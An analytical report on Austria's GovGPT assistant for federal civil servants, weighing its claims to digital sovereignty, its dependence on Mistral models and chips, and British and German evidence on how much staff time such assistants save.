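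The funding agency's summary gives Switzerland's Apertus and the Dutch GPT-NL as examples of national models. Apertus is intended to be open, trustworthy and suitable for administrative work, and its training data are publicly accessible. Allhutter and colleagues examined it and agree that it goes much further towards openness than most other models.

They still found two serious problems. The developers used large amounts of website text and assumed that its authors agreed unless they had explicitly objected. They also used text generated by other models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, especially in the late stage of training that determines much of a model's behaviour. Apertus therefore copies some of the American models' behaviour, and doubts about the copyright of their training data also apply to it.

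Allhutter and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will soon train a model without these problems. Training one would require a huge new collection of texts written by people, and they argue that OpenAI obtained its collection at high cost and under exploitative working conditions that a public body could not accept.

This considerably weakens the case for an Austrian model. The state could spend two years and a lot of money and still depend indirectly on the companies it wanted to avoid. Apertus still has an advantage over models with secret training data, because outsiders can inspect the data it was trained on. Because it is open, the BRZ could test it on LLM as a Service without repeating the Swiss work.

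### Ministries' own tools and commercial products

All federal departments back Public AI, so separate tools have no obvious advocate. The case for them appears mainly in the conditions of the March cabinet paper and in complaints about the BRZ.

One argument against an immediate switch is that a ministry that signed a three-year contract for a document assistant last year would pay twice. The cabinet paper has a clause meant to avoid this, under which existing systems are to connect to the shared infrastructure through standard interfaces until their normal replacement. But the ministers also wanted ministries to use individual BRZ services flexibly instead of getting blanket opt-outs, since the shared infrastructure is hard to finance if too many departments stay away. A ministry can apparently use less of it or join later, but is not supposed to stay out permanently.

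Another argument is that a smaller supplier may be faster or fit a ministry's needs better. At a workshop in parliament in April 2026, participants criticised the BRZ for being slow and expensive and for delivering solutions that did not meet expectations, according to Allhutter and colleagues. This is partly because the BRZ is not allowed to make a profit and has no basic funding, so it needs an order from a ministry or another customer before it can develop anything. A start-up can try out an idea before looking for customers.

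Some public bodies already buy generative AI from small companies and start-ups. Allhutter and colleagues also recommend that the administration always have more than one possible supplier for a given need, so that it is less vulnerable if one fails. But local suppliers can have security problems too. Allhutter and colleagues cite localmind.ai, an Innsbruck company that advertised control over data and had German authorities among its customers. In 2025, unauthorised people were able to access extensive localmind.ai customer data with little effort.

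The most obvious commercial rival is Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. These programs dominate in Austrian offices, so staff could use Copilot without copying text between windows. The cabinet paper does not rule out such products, since it allows cloud-based AI, under clear security rules, for data that are not subject to any duty of secrecy.

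It is unclear which ministries, if any, give their staff Copilot. Allhutter and colleagues concluded from their survey and interviews that public bodies consistently use open-weights models on local machines for generative AI. In their conclusions, they wrote more cautiously that new projects mostly avoid American cloud providers. So Copilot is probably not the standard tool in many ministries, but individual departments may well use it.

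The Ministry of Defence shows that a department can choose its own software without becoming more dependent on foreign suppliers. It is the only ministry that does not use the shared electronic file system, and its own system is based on a product from the Austrian company Frequentis. It is also moving from Microsoft Office to the free LibreOffice, after several years of staff training. Under the cabinet paper's military exception, it could presumably do something similar with AI. But few other departments have such unusual security needs, and those needs have little bearing on an ordinary chat assistant.

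### The Academy of Sciences' cautious view

Allhutter and colleagues finished their study in June, before the launch, and did not evaluate GovGPT. They studied the digital administration as a whole, using documents, interviews, workshops and an online survey. The survey received 29 complete responses from 24 public bodies: 12 federal ministries, parliament's administration, five bodies at provincial level and six municipalities.

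Almost all of them reported using generative AI in some form. Allhutter and colleagues got a mixed picture of whether the introduction of AI systems follows a strategy, and without a clear goal it is hard to tell whether a system has succeeded. In many cases nobody evaluates the system, and in others the contractor who built it does, which the researchers call an obvious conflict of interest. They also describe experiments that go into regular use without anyone studying the results.

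They do not say how many systems this applies to, so it does not follow that most AI projects in the administration have no evaluation. But the pattern is a warning for GovGPT, whose published results so far are mainly prizes and the number of people with access.

Allhutter and colleagues are sceptical that chatbots save time and see clearer gains in narrow tools for recurring tasks. They also recommend not neglecting older software that applies fixed rules. Officials can trace how such software reached a result, which is difficult with a language model. Austria already uses it to pay some families their family allowance without an application. Rule-based software can't draft a letter, but it is often the better choice when the law states exactly who is entitled to what.

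Allhutter and colleagues also worry that employees who leave too much to AI may lose skills, and that officials may correct fewer errors if they no longer feel responsible for the result. The researchers want employees to have time to try out new tools together and discuss what went wrong. The city of Vienna has such a format, called KITT, in which employees can bring their own texts and have AI summarize or analyse them.

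For the state as a whole, Allhutter and colleagues recommend an independent advisory commission on AI, systematic impact assessments and the ability to judge whether a task needs AI at all. They welcome the principle, adopted at the Tulln meeting, that the administration should use AI where it has a demonstrable benefit. The BRZ told them in an interview that a cost-benefit analysis is a central part of any well-planned AI project. The two sides' stated positions are therefore close, but they differ on timing. Allhutter and colleagues want the goals and the evaluation settled before a system goes into use, while the government is rolling GovGPT out to tens of thousands of people without having published a plan for measuring its benefit.

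### The Federal Council debate

The parties discussed digital sovereignty in the Federal Council on 3 June 2026, nearly seven weeks before GovGPT's launch. According to the minutes in the Bundesrat's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026), only Pröll named the tool, so the debate indicates the parties' general positions but not their views on GovGPT.

Pröll compared Europe's reliance on foreign technology with its former reliance on imported oil and gas. He presented GovGPT as a way to end the use of isolated solutions that leak sensitive data. Stephan Auer-Stüger of the Social Democrats, who are in the coalition, compared digital infrastructure to the water supply, which he said should stay in public hands. He would allow cheap public clouds for information that is already freely accessible. He also complained that procurement law makes it hard for officials to ask for open-source or European products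 without risking having the tender annulled.

Julia Deutsch of the liberal NEOS, also a coalition party, made the clearest argument for shared services. Federal, provincial and other public bodies often buy their own software, which in her view adds unnecessary costs and hinders cooperation. But Deutsch (2026) also criticised the lack of an Austrian authority for the EU's AI Act, because companies did not know whom to contact. She praised the Ministry of Defence for switching to open-source software, although that ministry is the best-known example of a department with its own solutions.

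Simone Jagl of the opposition Greens attacked the government for doing too little. She said the first progress report on digital sovereignty had been due in mid-May and she had still not seen it. Pröll said he had sent it to parliament on time the week before. The Greens had also asked how much the administration pays for Microsoft, Google and Apple products, and Jagl said the government had answered that this was too complex to say exactly. She called the missing AI authority, due by August 2025, a failure of digital policy. NEOS, a governing party, agreed with the Greens on that point.

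The right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) raised a different objection, with Werner Gradwohl arguing that digitising a bad process does not make it a good one. His colleague Manfred Repolust said much the same about bureaucracy. Both spoke mainly about citizens, businesses and rural areas, but their point also applies to GovGPT. If a ministry requires a report that nobody reads, abolishing the report would save more than having an assistant write it in half the time. The government has at least promised, in its March cabinet paper, to simplify administrative processes alongside the introduction of AI.

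Gradwohl also defended the right to deal with the authorities without digital tools, and Andrea Eder-Gitschthaler of Pröll's People's Party agreed. That right matters more for the state's chatbot for citizens than for an internal assistant. Bernadette Kerschler of the Social Democrats asked for training and warned against putting pressure on people who find the change difficult. Her points could apply to civil servants too.

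### Reactions to GovGPT itself

Kurier's report on the launch quotes only Pröll. It is unclear whether the opposition parties, the public service union or digital rights groups have taken a position on GovGPT. The union would have reason to take one, since the government links the tool to posts it does not intend to refill.

A lack of public criticism would not necessarily mean approval. An internal writing assistant affects citizens less visibly than an automated decision about benefits. Outsiders also have little to criticise while the model's name and any evaluation are missing. Austria generally does little to involve outsiders in such matters. Allhutter and colleagues cite the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, where Austria scored 13.38 for the involvement of universities, civil society and other non-state actors, compared with 82.48 for Germany and 91.23 for the Netherlands.

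In Germany, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger expects a comparable project, the government's own AI software Spark Workflow, to make administrative processes much faster. In the interview *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen* (Menhard, 2026), the digital expert Stefan Kaufmann says the minister has left many questions open. Kaufmann wants a different approach to modernising the administration. His criticism concerns a different product, but one could also ask what evidence the Austrian government has for the gains it expects from GovGPT.

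### Where the views part

Hardly anyone disputes that officials need a safer option than a private chatbot account, or that sharing basic services can save money. The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- **Does running GovGPT on state servers make Austria independent?** Pröll points to the servers and the data. The two studies give more weight to who trained the model and on what.
- **Will it save staff time?** The government needs it to, because it is leaving posts empty. Allhutter and colleagues want measurements first.
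- **Who answers for errors?** The ministers leave responsibility for content and decisions with each ministry. Allhutter and colleagues fear that staff will feel less responsible once they work with AI.
- **What does it cost, and who checks it?** The government expects savings from a shared service, while its critics want comparable figures and independent oversight.

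## Does running it on state servers make Austria independent?

Pröll told the Federal Council in June that the BRZ's AI infrastructure was entirely in Austrian hands. In the next sentence he called it an "Austrian or rather European" foundation, which better describes a system with a French model. He does not want Austria to shut itself off. To him, digital sovereignty means that the republic decides for itself whom it works with, because it always has a choice. By this definition a French model is acceptable, as long as Austria could do without it.

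GovGPT needs a data centre, chips, a model and an interface, and their suppliers are subject to different laws. The table below assesses what someone outside the Austrian state could do at each layer. For comparison, the last row describes an American model that a ministry uses over the internet.

| Layer | Who controls it | Whose law matters most | Read the data? | Switch it off? | Withhold the next version? |
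|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and operation | BRZ, owned by the state | Austria, EU | Only by breaking in | No | No |
| Chips | Maker not named, probably American | United States | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Model | Mistral, France | France, EU | No | No, if the licence is open | Yes |
| Interface | BRZ, possibly with outside components | Austria, EU; depends on the components | Only through a flaw or hidden connection | No | Outside components only |
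| American cloud model | American provider | United States, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pröll's statement holds for the first row and for most of today's operation. It is weakest in the last column, because Austria can keep running what it has but depends on others for replacements.

### Servers, chips and interface

The state owns the BRZ, so a foreign authority that wanted a ministry's chats would have to ask Austria for them, and no foreign company can terminate a hosting contract.

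Austria may still depend on other countries for the chips in those servers. Neither Pröll nor the BRZ seems to have said who made them, but the American company Nvidia dominates the market for data-centre GPUs and has most of them manufactured in Taiwan. Pröll told the Federal Council that Europe uses about a fifth of the world's microchips but produces only 7 percent.

A card that the BRZ has bought normally works without any contact with its maker, but dependence builds up slowly because cards fail, their software needs security updates, and larger models need more memory. The US government can also restrict the export of new cards. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Ten EU members, including Germany and France, would have kept largely free access, but Austria was not among them. The department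 withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. The rule would have done the BRZ little harm anyway, because it exempted orders of up to about 1,700 of the leading chips, which is probably far more than GovGPT needs.

It is unclear which outside software the BRZ's portal contains. *Austria Rolls Out GovGPT AI Platform Using Mistral and Open WebUI*, an unsigned item on the news aggregator Daily News, names Open WebUI, a widely used chat interface with public source code, but no official source appears to confirm this. If it is true, the BRZ can inspect the code, repair it and keep the version it has. The developers could still put later versions under stricter terms, and the BRZ would then have to accept them, maintain the old version itself or build a replacement.

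### Who owns Mistral, and what it could withhold

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, announced it was investing 1.3 billion euros in Mistral for a stake of about 11 percent. American investors, including Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part in the same funding round, so the company also has a good deal of American money in it.

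Mistral's ownership has little effect on the data, because neither Mistral nor its shareholders have access to them. It matters more for future models. A new owner, or the present one under pressure to earn more, could stop publishing model weights and offer new models only over the internet.

Mistral has released models under both open and proprietary licences. *MÖVE*, a German comparison of language models, lists Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the model permanently. It lists Mistral Large 2.1, released a year earlier, as proprietary. Under an Apache 2.0 licence, the BRZ could keep using its copy even if Mistral went bankrupt. A proprietary model would still run after a contract ended, but the BRZ might no longer have the right to use it.

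A permanent licence does not keep a model up to date. FFG's *SecuredGPT Ergebnisbericht*, which reports on an Austrian pilot project with locally run models, concluded that the publisher's reputation and regular updates are decisive when an organisation builds a model into its systems for the long term. Retrieval can supply an old model with the text of new laws but can't improve how well it interprets them.

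### What an exchange would require

The government replies that the local copy keeps running and the BRZ can switch suppliers. There is good evidence that replacements exist. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on German texts of the kind that public bodies handle. Only three are proprietary, and 28 have an Apache or MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two of the ten best models for summaries are European but not made by Mistral: EuroLLM 22B, from an EU research project, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B. They scored 0.767 and 0.755 out of 1, against 0.780 for Mistral Large 3, so GovGPT's summaries would probably not get much worse if the BRZ had to replace Mistral's models.

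Any change of model takes weeks of adapting and testing, and the BRZ would also have to check the new licence. Pröll was talking about the administration's IT in general when he spoke of three to five years for moving individual systems to sovereign alternatives.

Changing models could be harder if GovGPT searches employees' document libraries with an embedding model. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so replacing that model means processing every stored document again. If 20,000 employees had 50 documents each, that would be a million documents. The BRZ can avoid this by replacing only the language model and keeping the embedding model, if the embedding model's licence allows it.

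The other is adaptation. In the third phase of the plan by Krenn and colleagues, the administration would train small corrections for existing models. Each correction works only with the model weights it was trained for, so a ministry with a correction for tax law would have to train and test it again after a change of model. It could reuse the training texts and test questions, so the BRZ should make sure it owns them. Changing models is easiest now, while GovGPT has only general functions.

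The BRZ could most convincingly show that it can switch suppliers by running models from several of them side by side. The city of Vienna does this with its assistant, WienKI, which uses open models from Mistral, Meta and Google, according to the European Commission's portal Interoperable Europe. As long as the city runs its own copies and the licences remain valid, the two American companies, Meta and Google, have no more access to its data than Mistral has to Austria's.

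### The exception for cloud services

GovGPT's requests stay at the BRZ, but the March cabinet paper does not require this of every AI application in the administration. The Bundeskanzleramt allows cloud-based AI for "unproblematic" uses, meaning those without data that must be kept secret by law or contract. This exception is not limited to European providers.

A ministry could, for example, have an American model translate a published brochure or simplify text on a public website. A citizen's complaint would normally fall outside the exception, because Austria's Data Protection Act requires staff to keep the personal data they handle at work confidential. A draft law is a less clear case, because it may contain no personal data but still be confidential while the coalition is negotiating over it.

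The exception is sensible in principle, since there is little reason to protect a text that anyone can download. But the rule depends on the data, and the question in a request can also be confidential. If an official uploads a published pension law and asks how much the state would save by raising the retirement age, the question reveals a plan that isn't public. The cabinet paper does not specify who decides in such cases. In practice it will often be the employee, in a hurry, which is a good argument for sending everything to the BRZ by default.

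### What the CLOUD Act allows

American authorities can demand data from an American cloud provider even if the servers are in Frankfurt or Vienna. The US Congress made this explicit in the CLOUD Act of March 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act requires providers to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it.

Investigators still generally need a warrant to get the content of emails or files, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime. For some other records, a court order or a subpoena is enough. The provider can challenge the demand in court, but the act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain. In other cases, the provider has to rely on more general principles, which courts weigh case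 by case. A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the demand, so a ministry might never learn that its data had left the country.

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order for personal data is generally recognised only if it rests on an international agreement. A provider could therefore have to break either American or European law, and the ministry has no guarantee that the provider would follow European law.

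Encryption helps if only the customer has the key, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable data. But a cloud-based language model normally processes data unencrypted, so what the provider could hand over later depends mainly on what it stores.

The act matters little for GovGPT itself. The BRZ is not an American company, and a chip manufacturer does not control the data on a card it has sold. Mistral does business in the United States, so an American court might claim authority over it, but Mistral would have no Austrian requests to hand over. The act does matter for the cloud exception and for products such as Microsoft Copilot.

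### The blocked models of June 2026

Access to data is only one of the risks. *Blinder Fleck für viele Bürger* (Moschinski, 2026), an article in the German trade paper Behörden Spiegel, reported that in June 2026 the US government had two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, blocked for foreign users on security grounds.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms this. The company had released the models on 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

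The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It improved its safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), while Mythos 5 returned to selected American organisations.

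The block lasted less than three weeks, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Deutsche Welle). Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

A government assistant that used Fable 5 over the internet would have stopped answering that weekend. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that such controls can also affect internal tools that automatically pass requests to a restricted model. The damage would have been limited, because administrators could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which would have been good enough for writing a letter to a citizen.

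The case is still the best evidence for the government's approach. A foreign government cut allied countries off from an AI service without notice, for reasons unrelated to them. It could not have cut off access to a copy of a French model in the BRZ's data centre.

### What independence costs in quality

The strongest language models of late 2026 come from American companies, and the BRZ can't download them. If GovGPT gave much worse answers as a result, employees would have a reason to return to public chatbots.

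Dalerci and colleagues at the Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing company, ran the most relevant test, although it does not include the newest American models. They had the models summarize texts including EU laws, Swiss court decisions and publications of German ministries. The EU laws averaged almost 14,000 words and punctuation marks, while the summaries written by people averaged about 800. The score combines two measures of how close a summary is in meaning to the human one, a check of its facts, and the share of summaries that are in German.

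Mistral Large 3 came first for summaries with 0.780, and the tenth-placed model still reached 0.755. The proprietary Mistral Large 2.1 led in answering questions about documents, with 0.704 against 0.703 for an open model from OpenAI. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.767 for summaries, only slightly less than the much larger Mistral Large 3. This is good news for the BRZ because the smaller model needs far less hardware. At two bytes per weight, the 675 billion weights of Mistral Large 3 would fill 17 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the 24 billion weights of Mistral Small 3.1 fit on one.

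However, the averages combine very different results. Mistral Small 3.1 was the best of all 39 models on two of the four collections of texts but only 27th on the Swiss court decisions. The same model could therefore work much worse for an office that deals with appeals than for one that summarizes reports.

First place may also mean less than it seems. The researchers chose the models in April 2026 and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, but no models from Anthropic and none of Google's Gemini models. The comparison therefore cannot show how far Mistral is behind Fable 5 or later models. The scoring may also make the candidates look closer than they are, because a summary gets no extra credit for being better than the human one. GPT-4o Mini, which checked the facts, was also one of the candidates and shared second place.

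The gap to the strongest models probably matters little for summaries of ordinary documents, because several models that the BRZ could run are already good at writing correct, complete and readable ones. It probably matters little for routine letters too, but this is a guess, since Dalerci and colleagues did not test drafting. Officials could easily check by comparing drafts from GovGPT and a leading American model without knowing which is which. They could use invented cases, so no confidential data would have to leave the BRZ.

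Questions about long legal texts were harder, with an average score of 0.594, compared with 0.676 for questions about short passages from administrative documents. Differences in accuracy may matter most for "agentic" AI, which carries out several steps of a process on its own and which APA-OTS listed in July among the next projects. In a process with ten steps, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 90 percent of cases without an error. At 95 percent per step, it completes only about 60 percent. A difference that hardly anyone notices in a chat can therefore determine whether such a system is usable. The drawback of independence is thus small for GovGPT's present functions but could grow with the government's plans.

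Dalerci and colleagues criticise public bodies for choosing models by country of origin instead of testing them. Austria's preference for European models is an example, but on this evidence it has done little harm so far.

### Germany's AI cloud and Berlin's assistant

Germany has chosen private companies for its federal AI cloud. The digital ministry signed a contract on 19 May 2026 with the IT company SVA and T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, according to EU procurement data cited in *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026). The contract is worth up to 249.6 million euros over at most four years. The companies are to provide a platform for AI applications and the GPUs to run them.

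American authorities would find it harder to get data from these companies than from an American provider, although Deutsche Telekom has a large business in the United States. The German government has two suppliers and can invite new bids when the contract ends. Austria owns its operator, the BRZ, so nobody can buy it without the state's consent, but the state has no second company ready to take over if the BRZ does a poor job. German federal offices also have KIPITZ, an AI platform from the government's own IT provider, which is closer to the Austrian approach.

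Like GovGPT, the Berlin administration's assistant, BärGPT, uses a Mistral model, but its developers are much more open about it. CityLAB Berlin's *BärGPT* names the model, Mistral 3.2 Small, and points to the program's source code on GitHub, where other administrations can inspect and reuse it. Austria has more control over operations, however, because an outside cloud provider runs BärGPT's database, with certified security and servers in Germany.

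Fraunhofer FOKUS's study of Germany's federal administration, *Digital sovereignty and large language models in federal administration*, uses three criteria for sovereignty: whether the administration can switch products, whether it can shape them, and whether it can influence the providers. It concludes that for many typical uses, systems developed in-house make proprietary products from large, mostly non-European companies unnecessary. GovGPT does well on switching and reasonably well on shaping. Austria has little influence on providers, because it is a small customer and can hardly persuade Mistral to keep publishing its models' weights. It would have more influence together with Berlin and other administrations that depend on the same models.

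## Will it save staff time?

The government has apparently not published any measurement of how much time GovGPT saves, either from the pilot phase or from a user survey. In a September release on APA-OTS, Pröll said that Public AI brings AI to where it saves time in everyday work, but he gave no number. GovGPT's feedback function can help the BRZ find faults, but it is a poor measure of time saved, because the employees who use it are hardly representative of the staff and a rating such as "very useful" can't be converted into hours.

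International consulting firms and think tanks estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 25 percent, according to slides on AI in the Austrian administration published by A-SIT, Austria's centre for secure information technology. The slides also mention time savings of up to 80 percent. Both figures are best cases, not forecasts for a whole working day.

German administrations with similar tools offer little more evidence of time savings. Berlin's assistant, BärGPT, gained 13,000 users in two months, according to *How administrative staff use BärGPT in their daily worklife* (Gralki, 2026). That shows demand but not time saved. Users of AIGude, the state of Hesse's assistant, liked the interface and the webinars but wanted more knowledge sources and better answers, according to a government reply published by the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag. The government then changed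 the language model and connected more sources.

In an urgent motion of 20 August 2026, *Wird die Verwaltungs-KI AlGude zum Millionengrab für die Steuerzahlerinnen und Steuerzahler?*, the opposition Greens in Hesse (Fraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) asked how many employees had used AIGude, an AI tool for public administration, in the first half of the year and how much time it had saved. They complained that the digital ministry had not answered press enquiries on either point. Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) told its parliament in July that AI can and must make the administration considerably more productive, but it gave no measurement either.

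The most useful figures therefore come from Britain, where the government tested a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, twelve British public bodies gave 20,000 employees a Copilot licence. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, calculated by taking the middle of each range and counting the highest one as 60 minutes. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour, and 17 percent noticed no clear saving.

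Nobody timed the work, and the report describes no comparison group without Copilot. The Government Digital Service notes that the savings are self-reported and recommends reading them alongside other research. However, counting everyone in the top range as saving 60 minutes probably lowers the result a little.

The bigger problem is that people who did not use Copilot were evidently less likely to answer the survey. Only 2 percent of respondents had not used it at all, whereas Microsoft's usage data, which covered 14,500 of the licence holders, show that about 20 percent did not use it even once in a typical 30-day period. If that 20 percent saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average for all licence holders falls to about 21 minutes. If nobody outside the survey saved any time, it falls to 9 minutes. The second assumption is very pessimistic,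 but the survey cannot rule it out.

Other trials have reported much larger savings. Pennsylvania tested generative AI with state employees for a year and reported an average saving of 95 minutes a day, according to GovTech's *Pennsylvania's GenAI Pilot*. Office work in Pennsylvania and Britain is unlikely to differ that much. How participants were chosen and how they were asked about time savings probably explain much of the gap, so the average from one trial is a poor forecast for another administration.

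### What one British department found

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, evaluated its own 1,000 licences in more detail. Those licences were part of the same trial, so the department's results don't independently confirm the trial's findings.

The department gave about 70 percent of its Copilot licences to volunteers and about 30 percent to randomly selected employees. During one week in November 2024, it asked licence holders to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for. They recorded how long each task took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, and whether they used the result. The evaluators received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks. They also interviewed 13 users and 6 colleagues without a licence.

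According to the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a document, 0.8 hours on summarizing research and 0.2 hours on writing an email. It saved no time on presentations, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer, although only 14 of the tasks involved scheduling. Multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives a total saving of roughly 610 hours for 300 people in one week, or about 24 minutes per person per working day. This is close to the 26 minutes in the larger survey, but both figures come from people's own estimates, and only 32 percent of licence holders in the pilot returned a usable diary.

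Such estimates can be wrong, so the evaluators also watched people work. Six Copilot users and five colleagues without it did short timed tasks, and an analyst graded the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares these timings with the savings from the diaries.

| Task | Saving per task in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with / without (1 to 5) |
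|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 48 min | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |
| Making slides | 0 min | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 min | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

The results for summaries are promising for GovGPT, because summarizing is one of its three main functions. Copilot users needed less than a third of the time and made fewer mistakes. Diary writers believed they saved about 12 minutes per email, but in the test the difference was 13 seconds, and writing the whole email without Copilot took less than 8 minutes. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries suggested a large saving. They finished slides sooner but made far more errors, so someone would have had to spend the saved time correcting them.

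With eleven people for four tasks, one slow typist could change an average considerably. The department therefore treats the timings only as a supplement to the diaries. The timings can't show how much time Copilot saves, but they are a good reason to be cautious about the diary figures.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity, and colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data on it, and the result does not show that productivity stayed the same.

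Another British evaluation, at the Department for Work and Pensions, did compare users with non-users. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports estimated gains of 0.56 points in job satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points in perceived quality of work. But the department did not allocate the licences at random and had no data from before the trial, so more satisfied employees may have been more likely to get a licence. Employees also rated the quality of their own work.

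### Why estimates and measured work differ

Employees who estimate how much time the assistant saved them have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. They notice when a draft takes only ten seconds, but they may think of the fifteen minutes spent correcting it as ordinary work and leave it out of their estimate.

Checking can take more or less time with AI, depending on the task. In the diaries, users spent less time checking in 51 percent of the cases where Copilot helped with an email. They spent more time checking in 30 percent of the cases involving presentations and 29 percent of those involving program code. A short email is easy to read through, but finding a wrong number on a slide requires looking up the source. Some users did not check at all, which saves time that day but may take someone else more time later.

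AI also creates work. Suppose an official spends half an hour making an illustration with Copilot and estimates that it would have taken two hours by hand. By that estimate, Copilot saved an hour and a half. But if the official would never have made the illustration without Copilot, the office lost half an hour. To correct for this, the British department counted all the time spent on a task as a loss when the user would not have done it without Copilot or when the user discarded the result.

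The correction reduced the diaries' total from roughly 55 minutes saved per person per day to 24. The saving per task fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming and from 1.7 to 0.4 for editing documents. The correction is somewhat harsh, because a new task can be worth doing, such as writing a clear summary for colleagues that an official previously had no time to write. But a ministry that wants to manage with fewer people needs its existing work to take less time.

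Volunteers can also distort the result, because people who expect to benefit from a tool are more likely to ask for it and to learn how to use it. In the department, volunteers held about 70 percent of the licences but wrote 82 percent of the diaries. Roughly one in three volunteers returned a diary, compared with fewer than one in five of the people the department had picked at random. The evaluators found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but this finding covers only the people who answered.

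Saving time does not necessarily increase output. Some employees in the department used the time for more demanding work, others for training or a lunchtime walk. The saved minutes are also scattered over the day, and five minutes between two meetings are hard to use. Managers would have to reassign tasks before such savings could replace a post.

Training also takes a little time. Germany's economics ministry requires its staff to complete a two-hour online course before they can use the federal AI platform KIPITZ, the German government told parliament. An employee who saves 26 minutes a day makes up those two hours within a week, while one who saves 9 minutes a day needs almost three weeks.

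### From Copilot to GovGPT

British employees used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Officials using GovGPT probably have to copy text between programs, which reduces an already small time saving.

GovGPT also lacks some of Copilot's functions. The most common task in the diaries was transcribing or summarizing meetings, which accounted for over a quarter of the total time saved. The Austrian government is still preparing its transcription tool. Without the time saved on meetings, the diary estimate falls from about 24 to 18 minutes a day. The lower figure is probably a better starting point for GovGPT, though it assumes that GovGPT does all the other tasks as well as Copilot does.

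Time savings also depend on the type of work. Legal and policy staff in the British department found Copilot less suitable because their work depends on context and exact wording. Staff in human resources and communications benefited more. A ministry's central offices do a lot of legal and policy work, so GovGPT may save less time in the Chancellery than in an office that mainly answers routine letters.

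On the other hand, the British trials were at the end of 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. If the BRZ uses a recent Mistral model, GovGPT could need less correction than Copilot did then. The British results for summaries and drafts therefore seem reasonably relevant to Austria, but those for meetings, email and Excel have little bearing on GovGPT.

### How many posts the time could replace

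Twenty-six minutes is 5.4 percent of an eight-hour day. Across 180,000 federal employees, that equals the working time of 9,750 full-time posts. The expected retirements and the savings rule, under which the government refills only every second post, would remove 39,600 posts over thirteen years. GovGPT would make up for about a quarter of that loss.

The calculation assumes that all employees work full time and save 26 minutes each, that they spend all of this time on work their departing colleagues used to do, and that the savings rule lasts for all thirteen years. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

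| Basis | Minutes saved per day | Share of the day | Equivalent posts | Share of the 39,600 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British survey | 26 | 5.4% | 9,750 | 25% |
| British diaries without meetings | 18 | 3.8% | 6,750 | 17% |
| British survey, if only respondents saved time | 9 | 1.9% | 3,375 | 9% |
| Pennsylvania's pilot | 95 | 19.8% | 35,625 | 90% |
| Saving needed to replace all the posts | 106 | 22.0% | 39,600 | 100% |

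If GovGPT saved as much time as the British average, about 30,000 posts would still be uncovered. To close the whole gap, it would have to save each employee almost an hour and three quarters a day, more than even Pennsylvania reported.

The shares stay the same with the News.at report's figure of 250,000 public employees, because retirements and time saved rise together. But the shares depend heavily on how many employees have suitable work. Austria's federal employees include police officers, soldiers and teachers, who spend much of the day away from a desk. If only half of employees saved 26 minutes, GovGPT would replace 4,875 posts, or 12 percent of those lost.

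If the cuts are spread evenly over thirteen years, the savings rule removes about 3,050 posts a year. A saving of 26 minutes would make up for the posts lost in a little more than the first three years, and a saving of 9 minutes would cover about the first year. After that, GovGPT would have to keep getting better, or the administration would have to find the time elsewhere, for example by dropping tasks.

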